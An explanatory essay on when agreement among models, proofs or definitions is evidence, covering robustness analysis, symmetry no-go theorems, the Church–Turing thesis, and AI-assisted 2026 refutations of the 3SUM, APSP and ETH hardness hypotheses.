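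Harris illustrates the two possibilities with witnesses. In Room A, exactly one person saw a murder, and we do not know who. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and all have promised to give the same answer. A second matching answer adds no evidence in Room B, but it is useful in Room A even though both people cannot be witnesses, because the more people name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the real witness is among them. Harris concludes that agreement among incompatible models may have value, depending on how well the models cover the plausible ways of representing the system.

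Impossibility proofs often have incompatible assumptions. If one proof gives an AI system unlimited memory and another gives it a fixed amount, at most one of them describes a given system accurately. Their agreement could still reassure someone who does not know which description is better for the purpose, as in Room A. It would not help if both descriptions left out the same important feature, such as the system's ability to decline to answer.

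Dethier defends agreement among models against the objection that their assumptions are incompatible. He argues that the accuracy of the models' outputs is what matters. Newton's theory of gravity is strictly false, yet it predicts the positions of planets very well, and two models with different false assumptions could both be accurate about the same thing. Houkes and Vaesen argue that agreement within a family of models can't make us more confident in a result than we are that some member of the family is accurate. Dethier answers that experiments have the same weakness when they all use one questionable instrument.

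*Confirmation by Robustness Analysis* (Casini and Landes, 2022) gives a more detailed defence, using two models of a financial market. One treats traders like particles in a fluid that is changing state, and the other treats trading strategies like genes under natural selection. Both reproduce patterns found in real prices, such as the tendency of large price changes to cluster. Standard models, in which all traders are alike and fully rational, do not easily reproduce these patterns. Traders differ from one another in both of the new models, and Casini and Landes argue that the agreement between the models can support the hypothesis that such differences are necessary for the patterns.

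Casini and Landes attach conditions to their defence. If the background assumptions of different models depend on one another, repeating a test with the same model can sometimes confirm the hypothesis more than switching to another. A model with identical traders that reproduced the patterns would count against the hypothesis. They also require simulated prices to be compared with real ones, so the support comes partly from data. Two impossibility proofs lack that support if nobody has compared them with the behaviour of real systems.

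Dethier is right that the formula works the same way whatever the evidence is, but Harris points out that it is hard to find numbers to put into it. Manufacturers test scales against known weights, so we have some idea how often a scale is wrong. Nobody has a comparable record of how often formal limits proved in a given framework have turned out to constrain the systems that engineers later built, so the 0.3 in the worked example is a guess.

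### Updating on something that could not have been false

Correct theorems pose a puzzle for the Bayesian account because they are necessary truths. Someone who saw every logical consequence of their beliefs would already give each theorem a probability of 1, so they would learn nothing from a new proof. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, attributes a version of this objection to McLoone, Orzack and Sober, who argue that existing accounts imply that people learn from tautologies.

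Lehtinen replies that real researchers are not logically all-knowing, so they can learn which assumptions a result depends on. His example is Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra's model of predators and prey, which implies that a poison that kills both in proportion to their numbers will leave more prey and fewer predators on average. The original derivation assumed that prey thrive when predators are scarce, that predators thrive when prey are plentiful, and that prey cannot hide. Later researchers derived the same result for prey that can hide, which showed that the last assumption was unnecessary. They could then be more confident that the result came from the relation between the two populations.

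Deriving a result from a new set of assumptions makes it more likely that the assumptions still in use are needed and less likely that any dropped assumption is, often ruling that out entirely. Repeating an old derivation doesn't change these probabilities, unlike repeating an experiment, and dropping an assumption that everyone already thought irrelevant barely changes them.

In the worked example, the probability of 0.3 describes the reader's uncertainty before anyone has done the mathematics. Once a correct proof exists, the theorem is certain. The reader has learned that the limit follows from one more set of assumptions, but can still doubt that real AI systems satisfy them.

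Lehtinen accepts that this kind of learning is not empirical. Agreement among derivations can help confirm a claim about the world only indirectly, by showing that the claim depends on the same assumptions as something already tested. For example, climate models reproduce past temperatures and predict future ones. If several models show that both results depend on the effect of carbon dioxide, measurements of past temperatures lend more support to the forecast. An AI impossibility proof could gain support in the same way if its central assumptions also correctly predicted error rates that engineers can measure. Even then, the limit could result from a false assumption that all the proofs share.

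### When researchers look only for impossibility

We have assumed so far that the reader knows how many frameworks researchers tried. In practice, researchers who look for an impossibility proof and fail may publish nothing, so readers may see only the successes.

In the simplest version of the worked example, without a shared assumption, five proofs from five frameworks raised the reader's confidence in the limit from 20 per cent to 99. Suppose instead that researchers tried 20 frameworks and published only the impossibility proofs. If the limit is not real, they should expect about six proofs by accident, and the chance of at least five is 76 per cent. If the limit is real, they are certain to find at least five. Learning that there are at least five proofs therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.76, or about 1.3, so the reader's confidence should rise only from 20 per cent to 25.

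If researchers had decided to continue until they had five proofs, the ratio would be 1, because they would be certain to get five eventually whether or not the limit was real.

Selection weakens the inference from the number of proofs to a limit on real systems, but it doesn't make any of the theorems less true. A proof is valid however many failed attempts came before it, whereas a drug trial picked from 20 may owe its result to chance. Inferring such a limit requires knowing what happened in the other frameworks, including whether anyone found a system that meets the requirement. In the worked example, one such system would show that the limit is not real. In practice it might meet only a weaker requirement, as the nearly fair models that Bell and colleagues found do, but a reader who is counting proofs should still take it into account.

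Yampolskiy's survey of thirteen fields is open to this objection. He was gathering evidence that control is impossible, so his list does not show how many results in those fields support the opposite conclusion. The choice of frameworks can also bias the evidence. An author who wants to prove impossibility has reason to choose a framework known to produce such proofs, such as computability theory, where a reduction from the halting problem often takes only a few lines. In a fairer test, researchers would name the frameworks in advance, chosen because they describe real systems well, and then report every outcome.

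### Three symmetry theorems and a shared algebra

Dardashti's main example is the attempt in physics to combine two kinds of symmetry. Different frameworks agreed and the theorems were correct, but the wider conclusion was still wrong.

By the early 1960s physicists were sorting particles into families by means of internal symmetries, which exchange one kind of particle for another. They also knew the symmetries of spacetime, which shift or rotate a whole system or change its velocity. Particles in the same family had somewhat different masses, and some physicists hoped to explain this by merging both kinds of symmetry into a larger one. Three results seemed to rule that out:

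- In 1964 McGlinn used algebra alone. He assumed that rotations and changes of velocity leave a certain kind of internal symmetry unaffected, and proved that shifts in space and time must then leave it unaffected too. The two kinds of symmetry would exist side by side without mixing, and all the particles in a family would have the same mass.
- In 1965 O'Raifeartaigh dropped McGlinn's assumption about rotations and velocity. He proved that no larger symmetry built from a finite number of basic operations could give the particles in a family a set of distinct masses.
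- In 1967 Coleman and Mandula allowed infinitely many basic operations. They worked in the theory of scattering, which describes what emerges when particles collide, and concluded from some general assumptions about collisions that the two kinds of symmetry could not mix.

This sequence of theorems was good by Schupbach's standard. A critic could have attributed McGlinn's result to his assumption about rotations, or O'Raifeartaigh's to his restriction to finitely many operations, but a later theorem answered each objection.

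All three theorems nevertheless assumed that the basic operations of a symmetry form an ordinary Lie algebra. In such an algebra, any two operations A and B combine through the difference AB − BA, which must also belong to the algebra. This difference compares doing the operations in one order with doing them in the other. The order can matter. For example, if you give a book a quarter-turn about one axis and then about another, it ends up in a different position than if you make the turns in the opposite order. Lie algebras were the standard mathematics of continuous symmetry, and none of the three theorems covered symmetries that lack this structure.

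In the early 1970s several groups of physicists developed supersymmetry, in which some operations combine through the sum AB + BA instead. These operations turn particles of the type that makes up matter into the type that carries forces, and vice versa. Combining two of them this way can produce a shift in space or time, so the new symmetries mix with those of spacetime. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino, who published an influential version in 1974, had taken the idea from early string theory and were not trying to get around the three theorems.

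Supersymmetry is consistent with those theorems because it lies outside the class of symmetries they cover, but it refuted the broader belief that no symmetry of any kind could mix with those of spacetime. It did not fulfil the original hope of explaining the masses within the known families. Exact supersymmetry also gives related particles equal masses, and experiments have not found the partner particles it predicts.

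In the worked example, which uses invented figures, three proofs would raise a reader's confidence from 20 per cent to 67 per cent if they might share an assumption, and to 90 per cent if they could not. A physicist in 1967 would have found it hard to choose between those figures, because the theorems differed in their methods and in most of their stated assumptions, and the shared assumption that mattered was part of the language physicists used to describe symmetry.

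After supersymmetry exposed the assumption, physicists could prove a better theorem. In 1975 Haag, Łopuszański and Sohnius repeated Coleman and Mandula's analysis, allowing both kinds of combination, and found that supersymmetry was essentially the only new possibility.

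## Why did agreement count in favour of the Church–Turing thesis?

In the 1930s several logicians tried to define exactly what a person can calculate by following rules. Their definitions looked very different, but the logicians proved that they were equivalent. This agreement has held up for ninety years, unlike the agreement among the three symmetry theorems, which misled physicists within a decade. But the definitions could also have shared a fault, and logicians needed more than the agreement to rule that out.

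They wanted to define the informal idea of an effective method, such as long multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, and that gives the right result after a finite number of steps.

Logicians needed a formal definition of "effective method" because of the decision problem. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an effective method of deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is provable. They expected one to exist. If someone had found it, other logicians could have recognised it as effective without a formal definition. But proving that no such method exists required a definition, because the proof had to cover every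 possible effective method, including those nobody had thought of.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person can calculate by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, since a person could follow the machine's program by hand.

### Three definitions

The first definition came from the logician Alonzo Church and his student Stephen Kleene. *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (Church 1936) represents numbers as formulas and calculates by substituting one formula into another. The number 2 becomes a(a(b)), which means "do a to b, then do a to the result", and 3 becomes a(a(a(b))). To double n, we start with b and do a n times, then n more times, so doubling 2 gives a(a(a(a(b)))), which is 4. Church used the name λ-definable, after the Greek letter lambda in his notation, for functions that such formulas can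 calculate.

Kurt Gödel proposed the second definition in 1934, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. A function is general recursive if we can derive each of its values from a finite set of equations by substituting numbers for variables and replacing equals with equals. For doubling, two equations are enough if we already know how to add 2: d(1) = 2 and d(x + 1) = d(x) + 2. Substituting 1 for x gives d(2) = d(1) + 2, which is 4.

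The third definition uses the machine Turing (1936) described in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. The machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. It can double a number written as a row of strokes by crossing off one stroke, writing two new ones further along the tape, and repeating until it has crossed off the original row.

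### How one formalism simulates another

Church and Kleene proved that the λ-definable functions are exactly the general recursive ones. Turing learned of Church's work while preparing his own paper, and in August 1936 he added an outline of a proof that his machines can compute an endless sequence of 0s and 1s exactly when the sequence is λ-definable. He showed how to translate between the two definitions in both directions.

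Suppose first that a λ-formula M defines such a sequence. Applying M to the number n and repeatedly substituting eventually gives the formula for 1 if the nth digit is 0, or the formula for 2 if the nth digit is 1. Turing's machine writes down M applied to n, then lists all the formulas that the substitution rules can turn it into, comparing each with the formulas for 1 and 2. When it finds a match, it prints the corresponding digit and moves on to the next digit.

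Now suppose a machine prints the sequence. A snapshot of the machine consists of the symbols on its tape, the square it is reading and its internal state. We can code each snapshot as a single number. The machine's table determines each snapshot from the previous one, so a function, "step", turns the number for one snapshot into the number for the next. This function is λ-definable. Church writes the number 3 as doing something three times, so applying it to "step" and the starting snapshot gives step(step(step(start))), which is the snapshot after three moves. Applying n in the same way gives the snapshot after n moves. Further formulas find the moves at which the machine prints a digit and determine whether it is 0 or 1.

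### The argument from confluence

Before anyone had proved an equivalence, Church and Kleene had simpler evidence from trying individual functions. Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, recounts that Church had almost convinced himself that no λ-formula could subtract 1 from a number, but Kleene found one in 1932. After that, every calculable function they tried turned out to be λ-definable, and Church began to wonder whether all calculable functions were.

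When Church proposed defining effective calculability as λ-definability, Gödel called the idea "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church recalled replying that if Gödel offered any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would prove that λ-definability covered it. Gödel gave a candidate definition in his 1934 lectures, and Church and Kleene proved it equivalent to λ-definability. In 1936 Emil Post separately described a device much like Turing's and wrote that he expected it to be equivalent to the earlier definitions, which was later proved correct.

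These episodes made the agreement more impressive than agreement among definitions that someone had selected because they agreed. A sceptic had supplied one of the definitions, and Church and Post had both made predictions that could have failed. The evidence that Church made his prediction is weaker than the evidence for Post's, because it comes from a letter Church wrote afterwards.

In a footnote to his 1936 paper, Church wrote that the equivalence of two natural but very different definitions "adds to the strength of the reasons" for accepting them. In his 1952 textbook, Kleene added Turing's machines and several other definitions to the list, and called the agreement "a strong indication that this class is fundamental". Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, later named this the argument by confluence, which concerns agreement among definitions rather than impossibility proofs.

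Kleene gave less weight to agreement among variants of one definition, such as different versions of λ-definability, than to agreement between λ-definability and general recursiveness. The variants might agree only because they have so much in common.

Gödel drew a slightly different lesson in 1946: that Turing's notion gave computability an "absolute definition", meaning one that does not depend on the formalism chosen. What a mathematician can prove or define, by contrast, depends on the formal language used, and a stronger language allows more.

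### Two answers to the decision problem

Church and Turing each used their definitions to show that the decision problem has no solution. In *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, Church (1936) starts from a system of arithmetic with finitely many special axioms. By the argument of his earlier paper, no effective method can decide which formulas of this system are provable. He combines the axioms into one formula, U, replacing the arithmetical symbols with variables. A formula R, rewritten in the same way, is provable in the system exactly when "if U, then R" is provable in pure logic. A method for deciding provability in pure logic would therefore also decide it in the arithmetic system, so pure logic has no such method either.

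Turing had proved that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print the symbol 0. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the familiar version about halting came from Martin Davis in the 1950s.) For each machine, Turing wrote a logical formula that encodes the machine's table and the claim that a 0 appears at some point. He showed that the formula is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. A machine that could decide whether any given formula is provable would therefore solve the printing problem, so no such machine can exist.

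Two proofs by different routes made a mathematical mistake less likely. Hilbert and Paul Bernays, who had assumed in 1934 that the decision problem was solvable, even published a third proof in 1939 that it was not. But none of these proofs is evidence for the Church–Turing thesis. Church proved that no λ-definable or recursive function solves the problem, and Turing proved that no machine of his kind does. To conclude that no effective method exists, both needed the bridging assumption that their formal definition covered every such method. If someone found an effective method that no Turing machine could carry out, both theorems would still be true, but the decision problem might be solvable.

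### Could all the definitions share an error?

In 1965 the logician Georg Kreisel objected to the argument from confluence by asking, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Equivalent definitions either all capture effective calculability or all fail to, and their equivalence doesn't show which. Elliott Mendelson added in 1990 that they might all define a concept related to effective calculability but not identical with it.

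An earlier candidate failed even though two definitions of it agree exactly. In the 1920s logicians studied the primitive recursive functions, which we can define by equations or by loops that run a preset number of times. Addition repeats the operation of adding 1, multiplication repeats addition, and raising to a power repeats multiplication. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that moves up this sequence of operations as its input grows, and so eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function. A person can calculate Ackermann's function by rule, so both definitions leave out something calculable.

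The definitions proposed before Turing's also shared a weakness. Szabó (2017), in *Human and Machine Computation*, points out that Gödel and Church both analysed how to calculate a function's values within a formal system. Church argued that any function calculable in a suitable system of logic is recursive. His argument requires each rule of the system to be effectively calculable, which he interpreted as recursive. He thus assumed for single steps what he wanted to show for whole calculations. Hilbert and Bernays made a similar assumption in their 1939 definition. Further definitions of this type would have done little to answer Kreisel.

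### Turing's analysis of a human calculator

Turing approached the question differently. In the 1930s a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing asked what such a person can do in a single step. He argued for several limits:

- The person can use only a finite number of different symbols, because some symbols in an infinite set would look almost identical.
- The person can take in only a limited number of symbols at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
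- The next step depends only on the symbols in view and the person's state of mind, and only a finite number of states of mind matter.
- In one step, the person can change a single symbol that is in view, or shift attention by a limited distance.

A machine can copy each of these steps. It needs one internal state for each state of mind, and it can break up a longer glance or shift of attention into single squares. So if the limits are right, a Turing machine can do any calculation the person can do by rule.

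Some readers doubted that a mechanical state could stand in for a state of mind. Turing answered by imagining someone who does only one step at a sitting and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note and the symbols on the paper determine what happens next, so the argument doesn't need to mention states of mind.

This argument does not prove the thesis, because nobody has proved that Turing's list of limits is correct. Gandy thought Turing had argued "much too briefly" that a one-dimensional tape can replace two-dimensional paper. Gödel later objected that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its states might grow without limit. This objection seems stronger against a claim about mathematical thought in general than against one about people following fixed instructions. Turing said that all arguments for the thesis were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". But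 critics can examine his premises about people and paper one at a time. These premises do not assume that the steps are recursive, so he avoided the gap in Church's argument.

Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's work. The equivalence between λ-definability and his own recursive functions had apparently not convinced him. In a manuscript from the late 1930s, he defined computable functions using equations and said that Turing had established "beyond any doubt" that this definition was correct. Turing had analysed a person calculating with a pencil, but because the definitions are equivalent, his argument supports all of them, including Gödel's.

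The other definitions can also reassure someone who doubts part of Turing's analysis. If the limits of his machines came from the one-dimensional tape, for example, we would not expect the same limits in Church's formulas, which involve no tape.

### What agreement can support

Chen argues that mathematicians use this kind of agreement for several purposes that philosophers often fail to distinguish. One purpose is to justify informal proofs, in which specialists in computability usually describe a procedure in ordinary language rather than write a Turing machine program. They are confident that somebody could supply the formal details because of the many equivalent definitions and long experience of translating such descriptions.

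Another purpose is to show that a result does not depend on how we code the problem. Suppose we want to know whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once. This problem is NP-complete. But if we always list the points in the order of such a route when there is one, the problem looks easy, because the coding already contains the answer and a program only has to check whether the list works.

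A similar mistake appeared in an early definition of quantum computers. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani allowed any numbers in the rules of their quantum Turing machines. Other researchers showed that such machines could solve uncomputable problems, because a single number could encode the answers to the halting problem in its digits. The 1997 version of their paper allows only numbers that a computer can calculate efficiently.

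Neither purpose requires the definitions to capture an existing informal concept. Chen's example is theories about calculations that continue through infinitely many steps. Several definitions agree there too, and mathematicians rely on that agreement when they write informal proofs, though they started with no clear everyday notion of an infinite calculation. The Church–Turing thesis is the further claim that the formal definitions capture a concept people already had. Chen leaves the use of agreement as evidence for that claim to a planned second paper. For AI, the difference means that a limit could hold under every reasonable coding and still concern a formal property other than the one users care about.

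The equivalence between Turing machines and the λ-calculus is narrower than people often suppose. In *Confusion in the Church-Turing Thesis*, Jay and Vergara (2014) stress that Turing proved it only for functions on numbers. A Turing machine can compare any two formulas symbol by symbol and report whether they are identical, but no λ-formula can do this for every pair of fully simplified λ-formulas. Each system can simulate the other if we first code formulas as numbers, but Jay and Vergara argue that this is weaker than full equivalence. Their point does not refute the thesis as Church stated it, because he limited it to functions of positive integers.

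The agreement also does not show that Turing machines can do everything that any machine could do. The computer scientist Allen Newell used it to support such a claim in 1980, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this arguably a fallacy, because the definitions were attempts to describe what people can calculate by rule. Gandy noted that some imaginary machines that obey Newton's laws could do more if their signals travelled at unlimited speed. He therefore gave a separate argument for machines, proving in 1980 that a Turing machine can simulate any device that works in discrete, predictable steps and satisfies four axioms, even if many of its parts operate at once. This limitation matters little for AI programs on ordinary digital computers, which a Turing machine can simulate, but a claim about every possible machine would need an argument like Gandy's.

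### Why this agreement was unusually strong

Logicians could recognise many effective methods before they had a formal definition, so they could test each proposed definition against the same informal idea. Ackermann's function had already ruled out one proposal. Logicians also proved that the surviving definitions were equivalent, rather than just noticing that they led to similar conclusions. Turing argued directly for the bridging assumption, and the equivalences extended his argument to the other definitions.

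Karpowicz's three results about hallucination are not equivalent in this way. Someone who showed that one of his settings describes real language models well would still have to argue separately for the other two.

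## What happened to lower bounds that rested on the same unproved hypotheses?

Turing needed no unproved premise to show that no program solves the halting problem. Computer scientists have had much less success in proving that a solvable problem must take a long time to solve. They often settle for conditional lower bounds, which prove that a problem needs a certain amount of time if an unproved hypothesis is true. In fine-grained complexity, the field that studies exactly how running times grow, most of these proofs relied on three hypotheses, all of which AI systems refuted in October 2026. Before that, if two of the hypotheses each implied that a problem was hard, researchers took this as especially good evidence, which is a version of the argument from agreement.

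### The hypotheses

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −7, −3, 2, 5, 9 does, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and searches inwards from both ends for two others that cancel it. This takes about n² steps. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no algorithm can solve the problem in n to any fixed power below 2, such as n^1.99 steps.

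The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every pair of places on a map. If the road from A to B is 4 km, the road from B to C is 3 km and the direct road from A to C is 9 km, the shortest route from A to C is 7 km, through B. The classical method tries every stopover for every pair of places, which takes about n³ steps for n places. The APSP hypothesis is that no method can solve the problem in about nᶜ steps for any fixed c below 3.

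The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns logical formulas such as "(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)", in which each bracket has at most three entries. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true. In this example, setting y and z to true works. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables, or about a billion for 30. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) adds that for any fixed d below 1, even 0.99, 2^(dn) steps are too few once the brackets are allowed to be long enough.

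### How the lower bounds multiplied

Researchers used reductions to extend each hypothesis to other problems. If a fast algorithm for a problem would also give one for 3SUM, then that problem has no fast algorithm as long as the 3SUM hypothesis is true. Some problems reduce to each other in both directions. Vassilevska Williams and Williams proved in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that either APSP and several other problems all have algorithms with an exponent below 3, or none of them does. Other researchers later added tree edit distance, a measure used to compare RNA structures, to this group.

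SETH is about exponential running times, but it also yields lower bounds for much easier problems. Suppose we split a formula's 40 variables into two halves of 20. Each half has about a million possible settings. For each setting, we write a row with one digit per bracket: 0 if the setting already makes the bracket true, and 1 if it doesn't. A setting of the first half and a setting of the second half together satisfy the formula exactly when their rows never have a 1 in the same position.

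Finding two such rows is the orthogonal vectors problem. Comparing every row in one list with every row in the other takes about a trillion steps, as many as trying all 2⁴⁰ choices. An algorithm for orthogonal vectors whose running time has an exponent below 2 would therefore beat exhaustive search on formulas and refute SETH.

### Two supports for one problem

Nobody knew of a direct link between the 3SUM, APSP and SETH hypotheses, but 3SUM and APSP both reduce to a problem called Exact Triangle. In this problem, the connections in a network of n points carry positive or negative weights, and the question is whether three connections form a triangle whose weights add up to zero. Checking every triangle takes about n³ steps. MIT's lecture notes *All Edge Sparse Triangles, Exact Triangle* (2024) give both reductions but leave some details of the APSP reduction as exercises.

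The reduction from 3SUM starts with an equivalent problem about an array, X, of n numbers: are there two positions whose numbers add up to the number at the sum of those positions? Suppose the array has 10,000 numbers and the solution is X[1234] + X[2345] = X[3579]. The reduction builds 100 small networks, one for each possible number of hundreds in the first position. In network 12, three points stand for:

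- 23, the hundreds in the second position;
- 45, the remainder in the second position;
- 79, the sum of the two remainders, 34 and 45.

Any two of these points determine one of the three positions. For instance, 45 and 79 imply that the first remainder is 34, and the network's number gives the 12 hundreds, so the position is 1234. The connection between those two points therefore has weight X[1234]. The other two connections have weights X[2345] and X[3579], so the solution appears as a triangle in which two weights add up to the third. Reversing the sign of the third weight makes the total zero.

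Each network has roughly 100 points in each of three groups, so checking all its triangles takes about a million steps. The 100 networks together take about 100 million steps, which is n² for n = 10,000. If Exact Triangle had an algorithm with exponent 2.9 instead of 3, the total would fall from n² to n^1.95, and the 3SUM hypothesis would be false.

The reduction from APSP starts with an equivalent problem, finding a triangle with negative total weight. That problem involves an inequality, which the reduction converts into equations for Exact Triangle by cutting off binary digits. For example, to show that 6 + 3 is greater than 7, the reduction writes the numbers as 0110, 0011 and 0111 and drops the last digit of each. This leaves 3, 1 and 3, and 3 + 1 is exactly one more than 3. For any such inequality, some cut yields one of a few exact equations, so an algorithm for Exact Triangle can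 find a negative triangle by testing every cut.

Exact Triangle is therefore hard if either hypothesis is true. *Exact-Weight Triangle*, an entry in an online list of open problems last checked in August 2026, describes the problem as a "roof" over two pillars and states that hardness proved from it "holds under two independent hypotheses".

Suppose a computer scientist gave each hypothesis a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the two were independent, the chance that both were false would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, so Exact Triangle would be at least 99 per cent likely to be hard. But if they were likely to be false together, that chance could be as high as 10 per cent, in which case the second hypothesis would give no more reason to think Exact Triangle is hard than the first one alone.

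The reductions were a reason to doubt that the two hypotheses were independent. A fast algorithm for Exact Triangle would give fast algorithms for both 3SUM and APSP, so one discovery could refute both hypotheses. Anyone who thought such an algorithm had a 5 per cent chance of existing had to accept at least a 5 per cent chance that both hypotheses were false, so the figure of 1 per cent was too low.

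### Hypotheses chosen to be safer

Researchers knew that the hypotheses might be false and looked for weaker ones. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022) discusses an earlier proposal to assume only that at least one of the 3SUM, APSP and SETH hypotheses is true. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are false is 0.1 per cent.

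Chan and colleagues went further by replacing each hypothesis with a weaker one. Instead of SETH, they used the hypothesis that orthogonal vectors has no algorithm with an exponent below 2. For 3SUM and APSP, they allowed the inputs to be any real numbers, not just whole numbers. Under reasonable assumptions about the computer, a fast algorithm for real numbers also works for whole numbers, but the reverse may not hold, because some techniques work only on whole numbers. The real-number hypotheses could therefore be true even if the originals are false, which is why Chan and colleagues call them "even more believable".

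### One algorithm, two refutations

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses and their real-number versions. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had discovered the central algorithm while working on a cryptography problem, without human input during the session. Anthropic passed the algorithm to the two researchers in September, and they simplified and extended it. Claude then verified the main results in Lean.

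| Problem | Textbook exponent | New exponent, whole numbers | New exponent, real numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 1.998 |
| APSP | 3 | 2.9995 | 2.998 |
| Exact Triangle | 3 | 2.9983 | 2.998 |

The real-number algorithms use random choices, so their figures are for the expected running time.

The new algorithm solves a problem to which Exact Triangle reduces in turn. Suppose there are N people, N jobs and D skills, where D is much smaller than N. For a chosen set of person–job pairs, we want to count the skills that the person has and the job needs. In the cases that matter, checking these pairs one by one takes more than N² steps. Fast matrix multiplication can count the skills for all pairs at once in about N² steps, but many of those counts are unneeded. The new algorithm modifies a matrix method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 by leaving out the operations that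 contribute only to unneeded counts. Alman and Vassilevska Williams proved that this reduces the number of steps to below N² by a factor of D^0.063.

A single improvement refuted both hypotheses, because existing reductions carried it over to both 3SUM and APSP. Many specialists had come to see the skills problem, in its general form, as "one of the most reliably hard problems in fine-grained complexity", partly because both hypotheses supported that view.

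The real-number hypotheses gave little extra protection. Chan and colleagues had reduced the real-number problems to counting triangles to show that counting triangles was hard. With a small modification, the same reductions turned the new counting algorithm into fast algorithms for real-number 3SUM and APSP. A weaker hypothesis is at least as likely to be true as a stronger one, but it may be hardly any safer if the same discovery would refute both.

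### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that ETH was also false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. For brackets of any fixed length, OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula with n variables has a solution and counts the solutions. Its running time is roughly 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n). As n grows, this exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts ETH. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false as well.

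Anthropic published its own refutation the next day, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A Claude research model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, again without human input. Both companies had Lean proofs, so the second refutation added little certainty. Simpler versions followed, including one that Cook reported in late November in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

By the end of October, the assumption that at least one of 3SUM, APSP and SETH was true had therefore failed. The independent estimate of the chance of this had been only 0.1 per cent. In the weaker set of three, only the orthogonal vectors hypothesis remained.

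The refutation of ETH did not follow from the refutation of the other hypotheses. No known reduction connects satisfiability to Exact Triangle in the way that reductions connect 3SUM and APSP to it, and there was some evidence that no ordinary reduction could. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed reasons to think that satisfiability was different. One was that 3SUM can be solved with very few steps if only comparisons between numbers are counted, and nobody had found a comparable shortcut for satisfiability. They suggested that refuting SETH might take other techniques, but it was refuted within the month.

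### Why people had believed the hypotheses

Even without a reduction between them, the three hypotheses had a common basis, since people believed each one largely because nobody had managed to refute it. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, describes this in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Much of the post is a draft he wrote about two years earlier and published unrevised. His first reason for believing each hypothesis was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, which he called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. He also said he thought the hypotheses were true.

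Gasarch thought there was a better reason to believe that P and NP are different. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, so a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would give one for all of them. He wished for a similar theorem about 3SUM, which has only about 15 to 20 known equivalents. The Cook–Levin theorem does not show that satisfiability is hard, but it makes a fast algorithm more consequential and the failure to find one stronger evidence that none exists, because people who worked on any of these problems were in effect working on all of them.

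The failures would have been stronger evidence if researchers had independently tried a wide range of methods. Vassilevska Williams has since recounted how close she and others had come to refuting 3SUM and APSP. She was convinced that a related group of conjectures from 2019 was false, and she told many of her students how she thought someone could refute them. These "hinted" conjectures concern multiplying a matrix by a vector when an algorithm receives a set of candidate vectors in advance. She planned to modify a fast matrix method so that it computed only the answers needed, but the method she tried did not work. Her student Shyan Akmal tried a few more, and his notes had been untouched since March 2023. Claude's algorithm used the same approach with Coppersmith's 1982 method.

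After seeing the algorithm, Vassilevska Williams gave two publicly available Claude models the student's notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper that proposed the conjectures. Both models refuted the conjectures in less than half an hour, and a second request produced the algorithm needed for 3SUM and APSP. Without the notes, both failed in all three attempts. She concluded that the group had been about an hour of Claude's work away from the result.

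She already knew which of many old papers to supply, so the test did not fairly recreate the conditions researchers had faced. Still, it suggests that decades of failure were weaker evidence than they seemed. Researchers had abandoned a promising idea after trying it on a few methods, and outsiders could not tell this from a thorough search.

Fortnow had defended such hypotheses more cautiously in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, the Unique Games Conjecture and similar assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. His forecast about SETH held for ten years. OpenAI has since proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems.

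### What survived

The reductions are still correct. Alman and Vassilevska Williams consider the refutations a success for fine-grained complexity, because its reductions turned one new algorithm into faster algorithms for dozens of problems, including tree edit distance. Researchers had designed many of the reductions only to preserve some improvement, however small, so better reductions could now lower the exponents further.

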